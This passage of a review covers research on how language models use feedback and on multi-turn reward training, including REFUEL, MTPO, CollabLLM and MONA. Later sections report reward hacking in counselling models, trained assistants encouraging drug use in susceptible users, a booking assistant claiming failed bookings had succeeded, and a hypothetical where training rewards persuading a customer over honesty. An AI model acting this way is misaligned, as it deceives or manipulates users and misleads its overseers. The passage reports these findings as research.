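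*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models correct their answers when told what is wrong. Three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 had up to ten attempts at each question, across nine sets of questions. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without giving the answer away.

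The explanations helped. With them, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of a set of competition maths problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and every model levelled off below the score it would have reached if it had used all the good feedback. On the competition maths problems, the best models were 15 to 25 points short of that score.

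Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the errors that Claude still made at the end. On four sets of questions, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to resistance, meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude didn't use it properly. It attributed most of the rest to bad feedback. Human checkers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.

Some of what is called "resistance" may be an inability to do the task. One task used invented rules for multiplying five-digit numbers, and no model got more than 20% right. A model that can't do the arithmetic may fail however good the explanation is. The researchers found no link between resistance and a model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject, or the number of steps in the problem. Results improved somewhat when the model wrote 25 answers and threw out any it had already given, which suggests that repetition was part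 of the problem.

Newer models still vary a lot in how they respond to correction. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on seven sets of tasks, usually with up to five attempts and feedback after each failure. On coding problems, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted an identical program in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. A model classified 842 revisions from four sets of tasks as dealing with all of the feedback (44%), some of it (34%) or none of it (22%).

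In one case, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on earning extra money, with instructions to decline other subjects. The user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. The feedback was that it should have declined. All five of its attempts failed, because in each revision it kept arguing about painting and changed only which painting business it recommended.

Some revisions dealt with all the feedback but broke something that had been right before. For example, the apartment manager's second notice was short enough but left out the hours.

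Models' gains from feedback also had almost no correlation (−0.08) with their gains from independent new attempts. This fits Liang and colleagues' result that a model can improve at first replies without improving much at correction.

What the critic knows matters as well. On tasks that required specialised knowledge, Yen and colleagues counted how many of the requirements a model missed at first were met in its best later attempt:

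| What the model received | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a fresh attempt | 36.5% |
| Notice that the attempt had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

Critiques from a model that didn't know the criteria were no more useful than starting again. Users often know what they want, as the manager did, so their complaints may be closer to the last row. But a user who can't tell what is wrong with an answer is closer to the third row.

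A model can also accept correction too easily. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested chemistry models by telling them their answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The models abandoned 22–32% of their correct answers and fixed only about 6% of their wrong ones. The damage was greatest after preference optimisation. By the formula above, a second attempt at those rates would raise a model's accuracy only if its first answers were right less than about 16–21% of the time.

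Giving in and correcting real mistakes don't have to go together. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that the two rose and fell together when a reply was too short for the model to finish its reasoning. When the model had enough room, they no longer did, and correction became the larger effect in most settings. The study used multiple-choice questions and challenges without reasons, so it doesn't show how the models would respond to a user with a detailed but mistaken argument.

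### Practising with a teacher

If using feedback is a separate skill, a model should be able to practise it. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) uses maths problems for this practice, with one copy of a model as the student and another as the teacher. The student tries to solve a problem. If it fails, the teacher, which has the solution, gives a hint meant to help without revealing the answer, and the student tries again. The student earns a reward of 1 if it gets the answer within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise. The teacher doesn't need to be a better model, because it has the solution. In a separate check, such hints gave away the answer only about 0.3% of the time.

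The researchers trained one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash this way and another with ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning. They then gave each version a teacher on three kinds of problem that neither had practised: visual puzzles, competitive programming and puzzles about unfamiliar languages. The original model and the single-turn version both averaged 31.9, while the version trained on lessons averaged 38.9. Most of the gain came from the language puzzles, where the score rose from 42 to 56.

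This is one of the closest comparisons so far between rewarding single answers and rewarding the outcome of several rounds. But only the version rewarded over several rounds was trained with hints. A third version, trained on the same lessons but rewarded for one answer at a time, would show whether the model needed rewards that cover several rounds or just practice with hints.

The benefits extended to tasks with no teacher. The version trained on lessons beat both the original model and the single-turn version on seven of ten such tasks, which included Wordle, mazes and finding out a user's preferences, and it scored about five points higher on average. It did worse than the original model at editing code (18.7 against 21.3), but the single-turn version dropped further, to 12.2.

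In one example, the original model kept giving the same wrong solution to an equation after two specific hints. The trained model changed its approach after each hint and reached the right answer on its third attempt. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to respond more readily to feedback might make it sycophantic, and they call for further study. Their teachers always had the correct solution, so training gave the student no incentive to learn when to disagree.

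Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, also trained models to ask for feedback. All their training problems were complete from the start, yet the models got better at tasks where important details arrived over several turns. These are the kind of tasks where Laban and colleagues found such large drops in performance.

Feedback can make a model perform worse until the model has learned to use it. *RoboThink* (2026) added an AI agent's comments on a robot's movements to the robot's instructions. Without training, the comments made the robot perform worse. After the robot was trained to act on them, its success rate rose from 9% to 87% in one test setting and from 42% to 84% in another.

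### Turning criticism into better first replies

People would usually rather get a good reply the first time than have a model that responds well to complaints. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used written criticism during training to improve the answers a model gives before it receives any criticism (*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*).

Song and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer a question, read a critique by a much larger model, and answer again. Ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning rewards both answers, but the model can score well by relying on the critique, which won't be there when someone uses the model. They tried two methods to address this. In the first, they trained the model to give its revised answer straight away, as if it had never seen the critique. In the second, they trained it to predict the critique as well as answer the question.

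The first method also needed a change to GRPO. With standard GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right, which is common after revision. Song and colleagues therefore compared each revised answer's score with the average score of the first answers. If a quarter of the first answers are right and all the revised ones are, each revised answer gets an advantage of 0.75.

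The table shows how often the first answer was right on three kinds of puzzle and a set of maths problems. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the solver has to work out who is lying.

| Test | Original model | Single-turn training | Multi-turn training | Learning from revised answers | Also predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
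| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

Multi-turn training improved first answers no more than single-turn training did, with one large exception. Both new methods did better, with much larger gains on the puzzles than on maths. Learning from revised answers worked much less well when the researchers replaced the critiques with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, so the content of the criticism mattered.

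Critiques that follow a model's reasoning step by step may be especially useful. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that training on these critiques beat training on right-or-wrong rewards by 16.11 points and on reference solutions by 5.27 points. A reference solution can differ from the model's own in many places, while a step-by-step critique mostly affects the steps where the model went wrong.

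Written comments can also train the reward model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on an expert grader's comments alone learned as much as one that also had the grader's scores. People who know a subject might therefore be able to provide a useful training signal by saying what is wrong with a reply, without ranking it against others.

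Users write comments like these all the time. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from them without rankings, a reward model or a second attempt. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ the model's reply and $o$ the user's next message, the method gives each token of the reply an advantage of

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

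The numerator is the probability the same model would have given the token if it had already seen the user's next message. In the apartment manager's conversation, suppose the model gave the word "apologise" a probability of 0.6 when it wrote the first notice. When it also has the manager's complaint about the apology, the probability falls to 0.06. The advantage is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3, so training makes the word less likely. "Tuesday" is equally likely either way, so its advantage is zero. Single-turn training would not have used the complaint to adjust the first draft.

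*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the underlying method and contrasts it with earlier work that trains a model to write replies matching a given kind of feedback, then asks it for replies that would earn praise. Those earlier methods don't identify which parts of a bad reply were wrong.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 14,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT models. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges replies to single requests, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 37.9 to 46.1. The other three gained between 0.9 and 2.6 points. Scores for following precise instructions rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points, and most other scores stayed the same or improved slightly. These tests measure first replies, so they don't show whether the models also got better at taking correction.

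The method depends on the model interpreting the user's message sensibly. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, early studies trained only on the improved reply, without the criticism that led to it. Later studies kept the criticism in the prompt so that the model could learn how to respond to it, but this can also teach a model to follow wrong criticism. If a user rejects a correct drug dose and the model accepts the objection, Kleine Buening and colleagues' formula would make the model less likely to give the correct dose the next time someone asks.

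## Can preferences be learned over whole conversations?

A user's next message is evidence about the reply before it, but the benefit of some replies only appears several turns later. Raters can account for this by reading two finished conversations that began with the same request and choosing the better one. A rater could then see how many drafts the apartment manager would have avoided if the assistant had asked about length.

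A preference between two conversations covers every reply in both, so it doesn't show which replies mattered. Training has to identify them by estimating $Q$, the expected result of the whole conversation after a given reply.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Shani, Lang and colleagues call their method Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO). They first fit a preference model, which reads two finished conversations and predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward model, it doesn't give each conversation a score of its own. The value of a reply therefore depends on what it competes with. Leaving out the KL penalty, it is

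$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, P(c \succ \pi') \;\big|\; s_h,\, y_h,\, \text{then replies from } \pi \,\big]$$

where $c$ is the finished conversation and $P(c \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a rater prefers it to one held by policy $\pi'$. The competing conversation starts from the opening request, not from the current turn. After a bad first draft, even the best possible second reply may have a low value, because conversations that avoided the bad draft end better.

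In training, the policy competes with itself:

1. The current policy holds two conversations from the same opening.
2. The preference model estimates which one a rater would prefer.
3. The update makes replies that tended to lead to preferred conversations more likely.

If $\mu$ is the SFT model, $\alpha$ the strength of the KL penalty and $\eta$ the step size, the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) \;\propto\; \mu(y \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_t(y \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta Q(s,y)}$$

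This pulls the old policy slightly towards the SFT model and multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows with the reply's value.

The aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. This helps when preferences form a cycle. Suppose raters prefer discussions to lectures, lectures to quizzes and quizzes to discussions, each 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model has to give all three the same score. But a teacher who always lectures loses 70% of comparisons with one who always holds discussions, while a teacher who picks among the three at random wins half the time against any other teacher.

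Shani and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to such a policy under the KL penalty. After $t$ updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most a constant divided by $t+1$, and the constant grows with the number of turns. The proof assumes a program that stores a separate probability for every reply in every possible conversation. To train a language model, the researchers had to estimate the values with a second network and simplify the update, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

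The researchers tested the method on simulated lessons, in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model without being given the student's favored learning style, such as discussion. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the example lessons and supplied the preferences, and they trained small T5 models with 770 million or 3 billion parameters as the teacher.

For the single-turn version, the judge compared two replies at one point in a lesson. It had instructions to consider their effect on the whole conversation, but it did not see the turns that followed. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's lessons to the second's in 1,000 conversations. The MTPO results are for a variant that mixes the policy with the SFT model during practice, which makes the competing conversations more varied.

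| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

Another version of single-turn training gave the judge the continuation of the lesson after each reply. By a smaller judge model's assessment, this did no better than the version without continuations, and multi-turn RLHF beat both about 60% of the time. It is surprising that the continuations didn't help, because looking one exchange ahead had helped Zhang and colleagues' models ask better questions. Shani and colleagues suggest that labels based on continuations go out of date, because they reflect how the old policy would have continued the lesson, and the policy changes during training.

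No people took part in the lessons or the judging. Gemini Ultra both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the experiment shows that comparing whole conversations is a better way to meet Gemini Ultra's preferences, but not whether students would learn more.

### Two endings from the same point

Gao and colleagues use an ordinary reward model to score each finished conversation. Their method, REFUEL, starts from the same formula for the best policy as DPO, but puts the value of a reply in place of its immediate score. If $\pi_t$ is the current policy, the next one should be

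$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_t(y \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,y)}$$

As in DPO, $Z(s)$ is the same for any two replies at the same point in a conversation. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for a second reply $y'$ removes it:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right] = Q(s,y) - Q(s,y')$$

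The difference on the right is unknown. To estimate it, the program returns to the same point $s$, has the model reply with $y$ in one conversation and $y'$ in another, and continues both to the end with a simulated user. The final scores are $R$ and $R'$. By the definition of $Q$, the average of $R$ over many continuations is $Q(s,y)$, and the average of $R'$ is $Q(s,y')$. So $R - R'$ is an unbiased estimate of the difference in value. It is right on average but can be far off for any one pair.

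REFUEL adjusts the new policy to minimize the squared gap between the left side and $R - R'$. The mean minimizes average squared error, so with enough pairs the policy learns the true difference. REFUEL doesn't need a second network to estimate values.

In the example of the reference for Maya, asking first was worth 0.85 and answering first 0.76. One pair of conversations might score 0.9 for asking and 1 for a lucky guess, which makes asking look worse. Over many pairs, the average difference approaches 0.09 in favour of asking. If the model asks 10% of the time and $\eta$ is 10, the update multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{0.9}$, or 2.46, which raises the probability of asking to about 21%.

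The same example shows that even a preference between finished conversations can miss how much better one is than the other. Suppose a rater always chooses the conversation with the higher score. The conversation that starts with a letter wins 61% of the time, loses 19% and otherwise ties, because a right guess saves a turn. Its losses are less common than its wins but much larger. A method that learns only which conversation won would favour guessing, while one that uses the scores would favour asking. The problem would be smaller if raters often overlooked small differences.

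Gao and colleagues tested REFUEL with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, simulated user and GPT-4 judge as in their comparison of histories. At turn five, REFUEL beat the base model 59.4% of the time, compared with 46.8% for DPO trained only on the last turn, with recorded histories and replies.

That gap of almost 13 points reflects several changes. REFUEL's update extends REBEL's, so four versions of REBEL allow a cleaner comparison. In the table, the first figure is the win rate at turn five and the second is the average over all five turns.

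| What training rewards | Recorded histories | The model's own histories |
|---|---|---|
| The last reply only | 48.4% / 51.5% | 57.8% / 54.2% |
| Any reply, by the final result | 54.6% / 54.2% | 59.4% / 56.3% (REFUEL) |

When only the last reply was trained, switching from recorded histories to the model's own raised the turn-five win rate by 9.4 points. Rewarding replies by the final result then added only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance with 500 conversations. The same change added 6.2 points with recorded histories. Most of REFUEL's advantage late in a conversation could therefore come from removing covariate shift, with a smaller contribution from the multi-turn reward.

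The benefit of the multi-turn reward was larger in the experiment that took user questions from the datasets. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons on UltraInteract, compared with 73.4% for last-turn training on the model's own histories. On Anthropic's conversations, the figures were 82.8% and 80.2%. Since the user's messages were fixed, the model can't have gained by getting more information from the user. It may have learned to write replies that made its own later ones easier, or it may have just benefited from training on every turn.

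Gao and colleagues also report that on long dialogues their 8B model outperforms Llama-3.1-70B, the model that played the user. When both were compared with the same base model, the 8B model had a higher win rate only at turn four (56.2% against 53.0%) and turn five (59.4% against 55.4%). It trailed at turn one (54.6% against 70.4%) and on average (56.3% against 61.2%).

REFUEL can learn only from replies that the policy sometimes writes. If a model almost never asks questions, few pairs will include a question and the conversation that follows it. The method also takes a lot of compute, because each comparison at one turn requires generating two continuations to the end of the conversation.

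*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by having a fixed model hold all the practice conversations before training starts. After each wrong answer, the user says only that it is incorrect. Supervised fine-tuning then gives more weight to sessions that reached the right answer quickly. This did at least as well as multi-turn reinforcement learning on mathematical and general reasoning. But the method trains only on the last reply of each session, because training on every reply in a successful session would also reward the wrong answers that came before the right one.

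### Looking a few turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also judge a reply by what follows it, but usually simulate only the next couple of turns. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal that the assistant can't see. The reward for the resulting conversation is

$$R = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{interactivity}$$

Task success might mean writing a program that passes its tests or a document close to a reference article. The second term penalizes how much the user has to read and write, and a language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

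In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, writes one immediately, assuming the user also wants to remove common words. CollabLLM first asks about such choices. A judge scoring immediate helpfulness rated the base model's reply higher because it looked more complete. A score for task success alone gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the next few turns were simulated, the question received a much higher reward.

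On a document-writing task, the researchers compared a reward that accounts for later turns with the same reward calculated immediately. Accounting for later turns led to better documents, less text for the user to read and more interactive conversations. This supports the multi-turn reward, though the user in these conversations was simulated.

The researchers then had 201 people from Mechanical Turk write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. The assistants were CollabLLM, the base model, and the base model instructed to ask questions. Compared with the base model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. With CollabLLM, 56.9% of people rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% with the base model. The instruction to ask questions made the base model slower to work with, and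 one person complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

So the training helped real people, and it did more than a simple instruction could. But the study didn't include a model trained with the immediate reward, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead.

CollabLLM also asked for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4% for the base model. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3%. By these figures, it makes the right choice more often than the base model only if at least a third of the questions are ambiguous.

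### Rewarding caution directly

A developer can also reward a model for asking questions without simulating any conversation. In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) had a language model remove one or two conditions from maths problems to make them unsolvable. They still rewarded the model in training for single replies. On a complete problem, it received a reward of 1 for the right answer. On an incomplete one, it received 1 for asking a question, discussing the problem, expressing uncertainty or declining to answer.

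The ICPO paper tests Qwen2.5 models on problems that a user reveals piece by piece, following Laban and colleagues' method. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.4 before training, 47.2 after ordinary training with checked answers and 55.4 after training with ICPO. The corresponding scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were 17.0, 26.1 and 32.8. When the user gave the whole problem at the start, scores were about the same with either kind of training. The paper reports an average improvement of 75% over ordinary training, but that is the gain over the untrained models, and the gain over ordinary training is about 22%.

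Wang and colleagues also argue that ordinary training makes models more likely to get lost in conversation. The training did make the models answer incomplete problems more often, but their scores in conversation rose, probably because they had become better at maths.

ICPO takes much less compute than simulating conversations, but its reward doesn't distinguish good questions from bad ones. A refusal gets the same reward as a request for exactly the missing number. The test also has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues' test, because it doesn't penalize a model for waiting.

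### Do simulated users behave like people?

REFUEL and CollabLLM depend on a language model that plays the user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of this model matters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same algorithm and the same judges, changing only the simulated user.

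One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to act like a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Then 283 people did writing tasks with pairs of assistants, choosing between their two replies at every turn. The researchers also used WildBench, a test built from real conversations, and measured how each assistant did with both simulators.

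| Simulated user in training | People's preference over the untrained assistant | WildBench win rate over the untrained assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-playing model | 50.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Model fine-tuned on real users | 58.1% | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people did not like its replies any more than the untrained assistant's. A developer who tested the assistant only with the role-playing user would have seen a large improvement that did not exist for real users.

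Suh and colleagues attribute this to the role-playing model's predictable, cooperative messages. Real users leave things out, phrase things confusingly and get frustrated. Starting with real opening messages and adding personalities such as "impatient" raised the WildBench win rate to 61.3%, still below the fine-tuned simulator's 68.4%. A larger, newer role-playing model made no clear difference, but a larger fine-tuned simulator, with 32 billion parameters, raised the win rate to 75.0%.

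CollabLLM's simulated user was also a role-playing model, yet the assistant trained with it did help real people. The results may differ partly because the two studies measured success differently. CollabLLM's participants worked with one assistant throughout and rated the session. Suh and colleagues' participants picked one of two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from their choice. A question whose benefit appears three turns later would get little credit in the second design. The assistants also differed in size and in how the researchers calculated the rewards.

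An overly cooperative simulator can hide failures in testing too. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with a mental health support chatbot. General-purpose models playing users were unrealistically compliant, and the chatbot made fewer mistakes with them than with real users. Fine-tuning a simulator on real sessions brought the chatbot's overall rate of mistakes close to its rate with real users, but made the simulator's language repetitive.

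Zhu and colleagues then trained a second model to detect simulated users and trained the simulator to avoid detection. After two rounds, the correlation between simulated and real failure rates across 14 chatbots rose from 0.53 to 0.82. They used the simulator to evaluate chatbots, not to train them. Training an assistant with the simulator would change the assistant's behaviour, and the simulator might no longer predict how people would respond.

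### Learning from real conversations

Developers could avoid simulated users by training on conversations that people have already had. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a Meta study by Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. About 26.5% retried an earlier request and gave feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. After the fifth turn, the share was 83%. Only 1.25% of all messages expressed satisfaction, so a developer who counted only praise would miss most of the feedback.

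When a user gave feedback, the researchers had a model revise its previous reply to address it, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the revision to the original. For requests without feedback, they generated 64 replies and had a reward model pick the best and worst, guided by a summary of what that user had liked before. This second method won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of single requests, and beat the other methods they tried.

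Both methods use a real person's later messages but still compare single replies, so they don't measure whether a reply improved the rest of the conversation. Jin and colleagues' data also has a mismatch like the one in HelpSteer3-Preference. They kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from Llama-3.1-8B, so a user's complaint may not fit the new reply. They removed rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, which helps only if the reward model gives better replies higher scores.

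The reasoning experiment had no collection of real conversations to draw on, so it used simulated users again. The simulated users pointed out which step of a maths solution looked wrong but didn't correct it. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

Recorded conversations also can't supply the two continuations that REFUEL needs, because each contains only the one that happened. Developers could use real conversations to build a better simulator, as Suh and colleagues did, and then generate both continuations with it.

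### Scoring a conversation

Even with realistic users, a person or a model has to judge the finished conversation. Raters take a long time to compare whole conversations, so most public preference data contains pairs that differ only in the last turn. A reward model trained on these pairs may not detect when an assistant has contradicted itself or forgotten an earlier request.

In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro plays both the user and the assistant and continues the same conversation twice. In one version, a hidden instruction makes each of the assistant's replies worse, for instance by having it ignore a constraint. The researchers train a 9-billion-parameter reward model on 31,000 of these pairs and about 73,000 ordinary ones.

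To test it, they had an assistant write several candidate replies at each of three turns and continued with the one the reward model scored highest. Gemini judged the resulting conversations better than those produced using a reward model trained without the extra data. The advantage generally grew with the number of candidates.

However, Gemini generated the training pairs, played the user in the test and judged the results. The bad conversations also contain a faulty reply at every turn, so a reward model could recognise them by adding up the faults, without learning that a complete, polite first reply can cause problems later. To teach that, the pairs would have to include replies that look good but lead to worse outcomes.

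A reward model can also predict raters' choices well and still fail once a policy is trained against it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found this in simulated counselling, in a study from the company Sword Health titled *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a model on scores from a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences, and tested it on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations. When the reward-model scores kept rising while the benchmark scores fell, they took this as a sign of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward while failing at what it was meant to measure.

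In single-turn training, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end of training, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. Starting one reply this way is harmless, but a reward model that scores replies separately can't detect the repetition across them. The researchers thought multi-turn training might help, because the reward model could then detect the repetition from the conversation history.

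They had the model write up to four replies to a simulated patient and rewarded it with the replies' average score. Again, reward-model scores rose throughout, while MindEval scores improved at first and then fell. Some of the model's habits were the same as in single-turn training, such as packing several questions into one reply or offering the patient options to choose from.

The experiment shows that practising in conversation doesn't prevent reward hacking. But its reward averaged the scores of single replies, so it didn't test a reward based on how much the patient had been helped by the end. Such a reward might be harder to exploit with a phrase like "Okay", but it would still need a judge who could recognise real help.

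Correcting the reward model didn't solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs that favoured good replies without the known bad habits and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained against it developed mostly different habits, and its MindEval score again rose and then fell.

Looking for new habits during training worked better. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of replies and described undesirable patterns that the reward model seemed to favour. A second model then checked every reply for these patterns, and each one it found lowered the reward. In single-turn training, this raised the final MindEval score from 3.37 to 3.80. In multi-turn training, the score stayed high after the ordinary method's score had begun to fall. The same language model proposed the penalties and judged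 the main results, but another judge also scored the single-turn model higher with penalties than without. The method can catch a habit only after it appears in the model's replies.

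## Is judging one reply at a time also a safeguard?

Multi-turn training can teach an assistant to ask which kind of reference Maya needs. But it can also teach the assistant to change what the user wants if that leads to higher scores later, whereas single-turn training doesn't reward a reply for its effect on later scores.

Suppose a customer wants a laptop that is easy to repair, and the shop has none. The assistant can say so, which earns 0.8, or suggest that repairs hardly matter any more, which sounds evasive and earns 0.6. Either way, it then recommends a laptop. After the honest reply, the customer still cares about repairs and scores the recommendation 0.4, for a total of 1.2. After the persuasive reply, the customer has stopped caring and scores it 0.9, for a total of 1.5. Training on the total therefore favours persuasion, while single-turn training favours the honest reply because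 it scores higher on its own.

The protection depends on the customer disliking the persuasive reply at first. If that reply had scored 0.85 immediately, single-turn training would have favoured it too.

### Learning to please susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. After each round of conversations, they updated the model with KTO, a method similar to DPO that learns from individual replies labelled good or bad instead of pairs.

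In one setting, a user tells an AI therapist about a temptation, such as drug use, and approves of replies that support giving in to it. In another, the assistant tries to book a ticket but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the tool and reacts badly to news of an error. The other two settings are political questions and advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist encouraged drug use and violence. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

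The researchers then made only 2% of the therapist's users susceptible, meaning they would approve of harmful replies. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave the others appropriate advice. It scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

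Two remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the therapist's harmful behaviour but made the model look safer on the public tests. When GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking instead.

The therapy and political conversations were one turn long, so a reward for a single reply was enough to teach a model to pick out susceptible users. The other two settings had two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten steps and found no clear increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. The study therefore shows that users' approval can be a dangerous reward even for one reply, but it doesn't show that longer conversations increase the danger.

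Paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 were an exception, since they held the conversations themselves.

Simulated users may also misrepresent how sycophancy develops. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more so. In real conversations, when one side became more sycophantic, the other tended to as well, whereas in simulated ones the model became less sycophantic as the user became more so. An experiment with simulated users could therefore miss a gradual escalation that would occur with real people.

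### Rewarding longer conversations

A developer can also reward a chatbot for keeping people talking. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) did this on Chai, an app where people chat with artificial friends and fictional characters. They trained reward models on past conversations to predict what the user would do after a reply. The chatbot then wrote several replies, usually four, and sent the one with the highest score. This selects among replies without changing the chatbot's parameters, so it isn't reinforcement learning.

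Across the experiments, average conversation length rose by up to 70%. A 30-day trial compared three reward models with the same chatbot using none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user would continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user would not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

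Choosing replies that would keep the user talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in returning users. The first two rows differ in returning users by about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not certain. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the extra conversation helped users.

Rewarding a reply for continuing the conversation is different from rewarding it for being helpful. In the apartment manager's exchange, a reward for continuing would favor the long first notice, which led to another message, over the correct third version, which ended the conversation. CollabLLM's reward instead subtracts points for length.

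Chai's software chose one reply at a time, but the reward model had learned from what users did next. Optimising single replies therefore doesn't stop users' later behaviour from affecting the reward, because the labels can depend on that behaviour.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a rule for what the labels may contain. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the method works as follows:

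1. The model takes one step, such as writing a reply or calling a tool.
2. An overseer, which can be a person or another model, scores the immediate result and adds an estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer doesn't observe what actually follows.
3. Training uses only these two scores to make the step more or less likely. Rewards from later steps don't count towards it.

For a step $a_i$ taken in situation $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA maximise

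$$\text{Ordinary:}\quad r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA:}\quad r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

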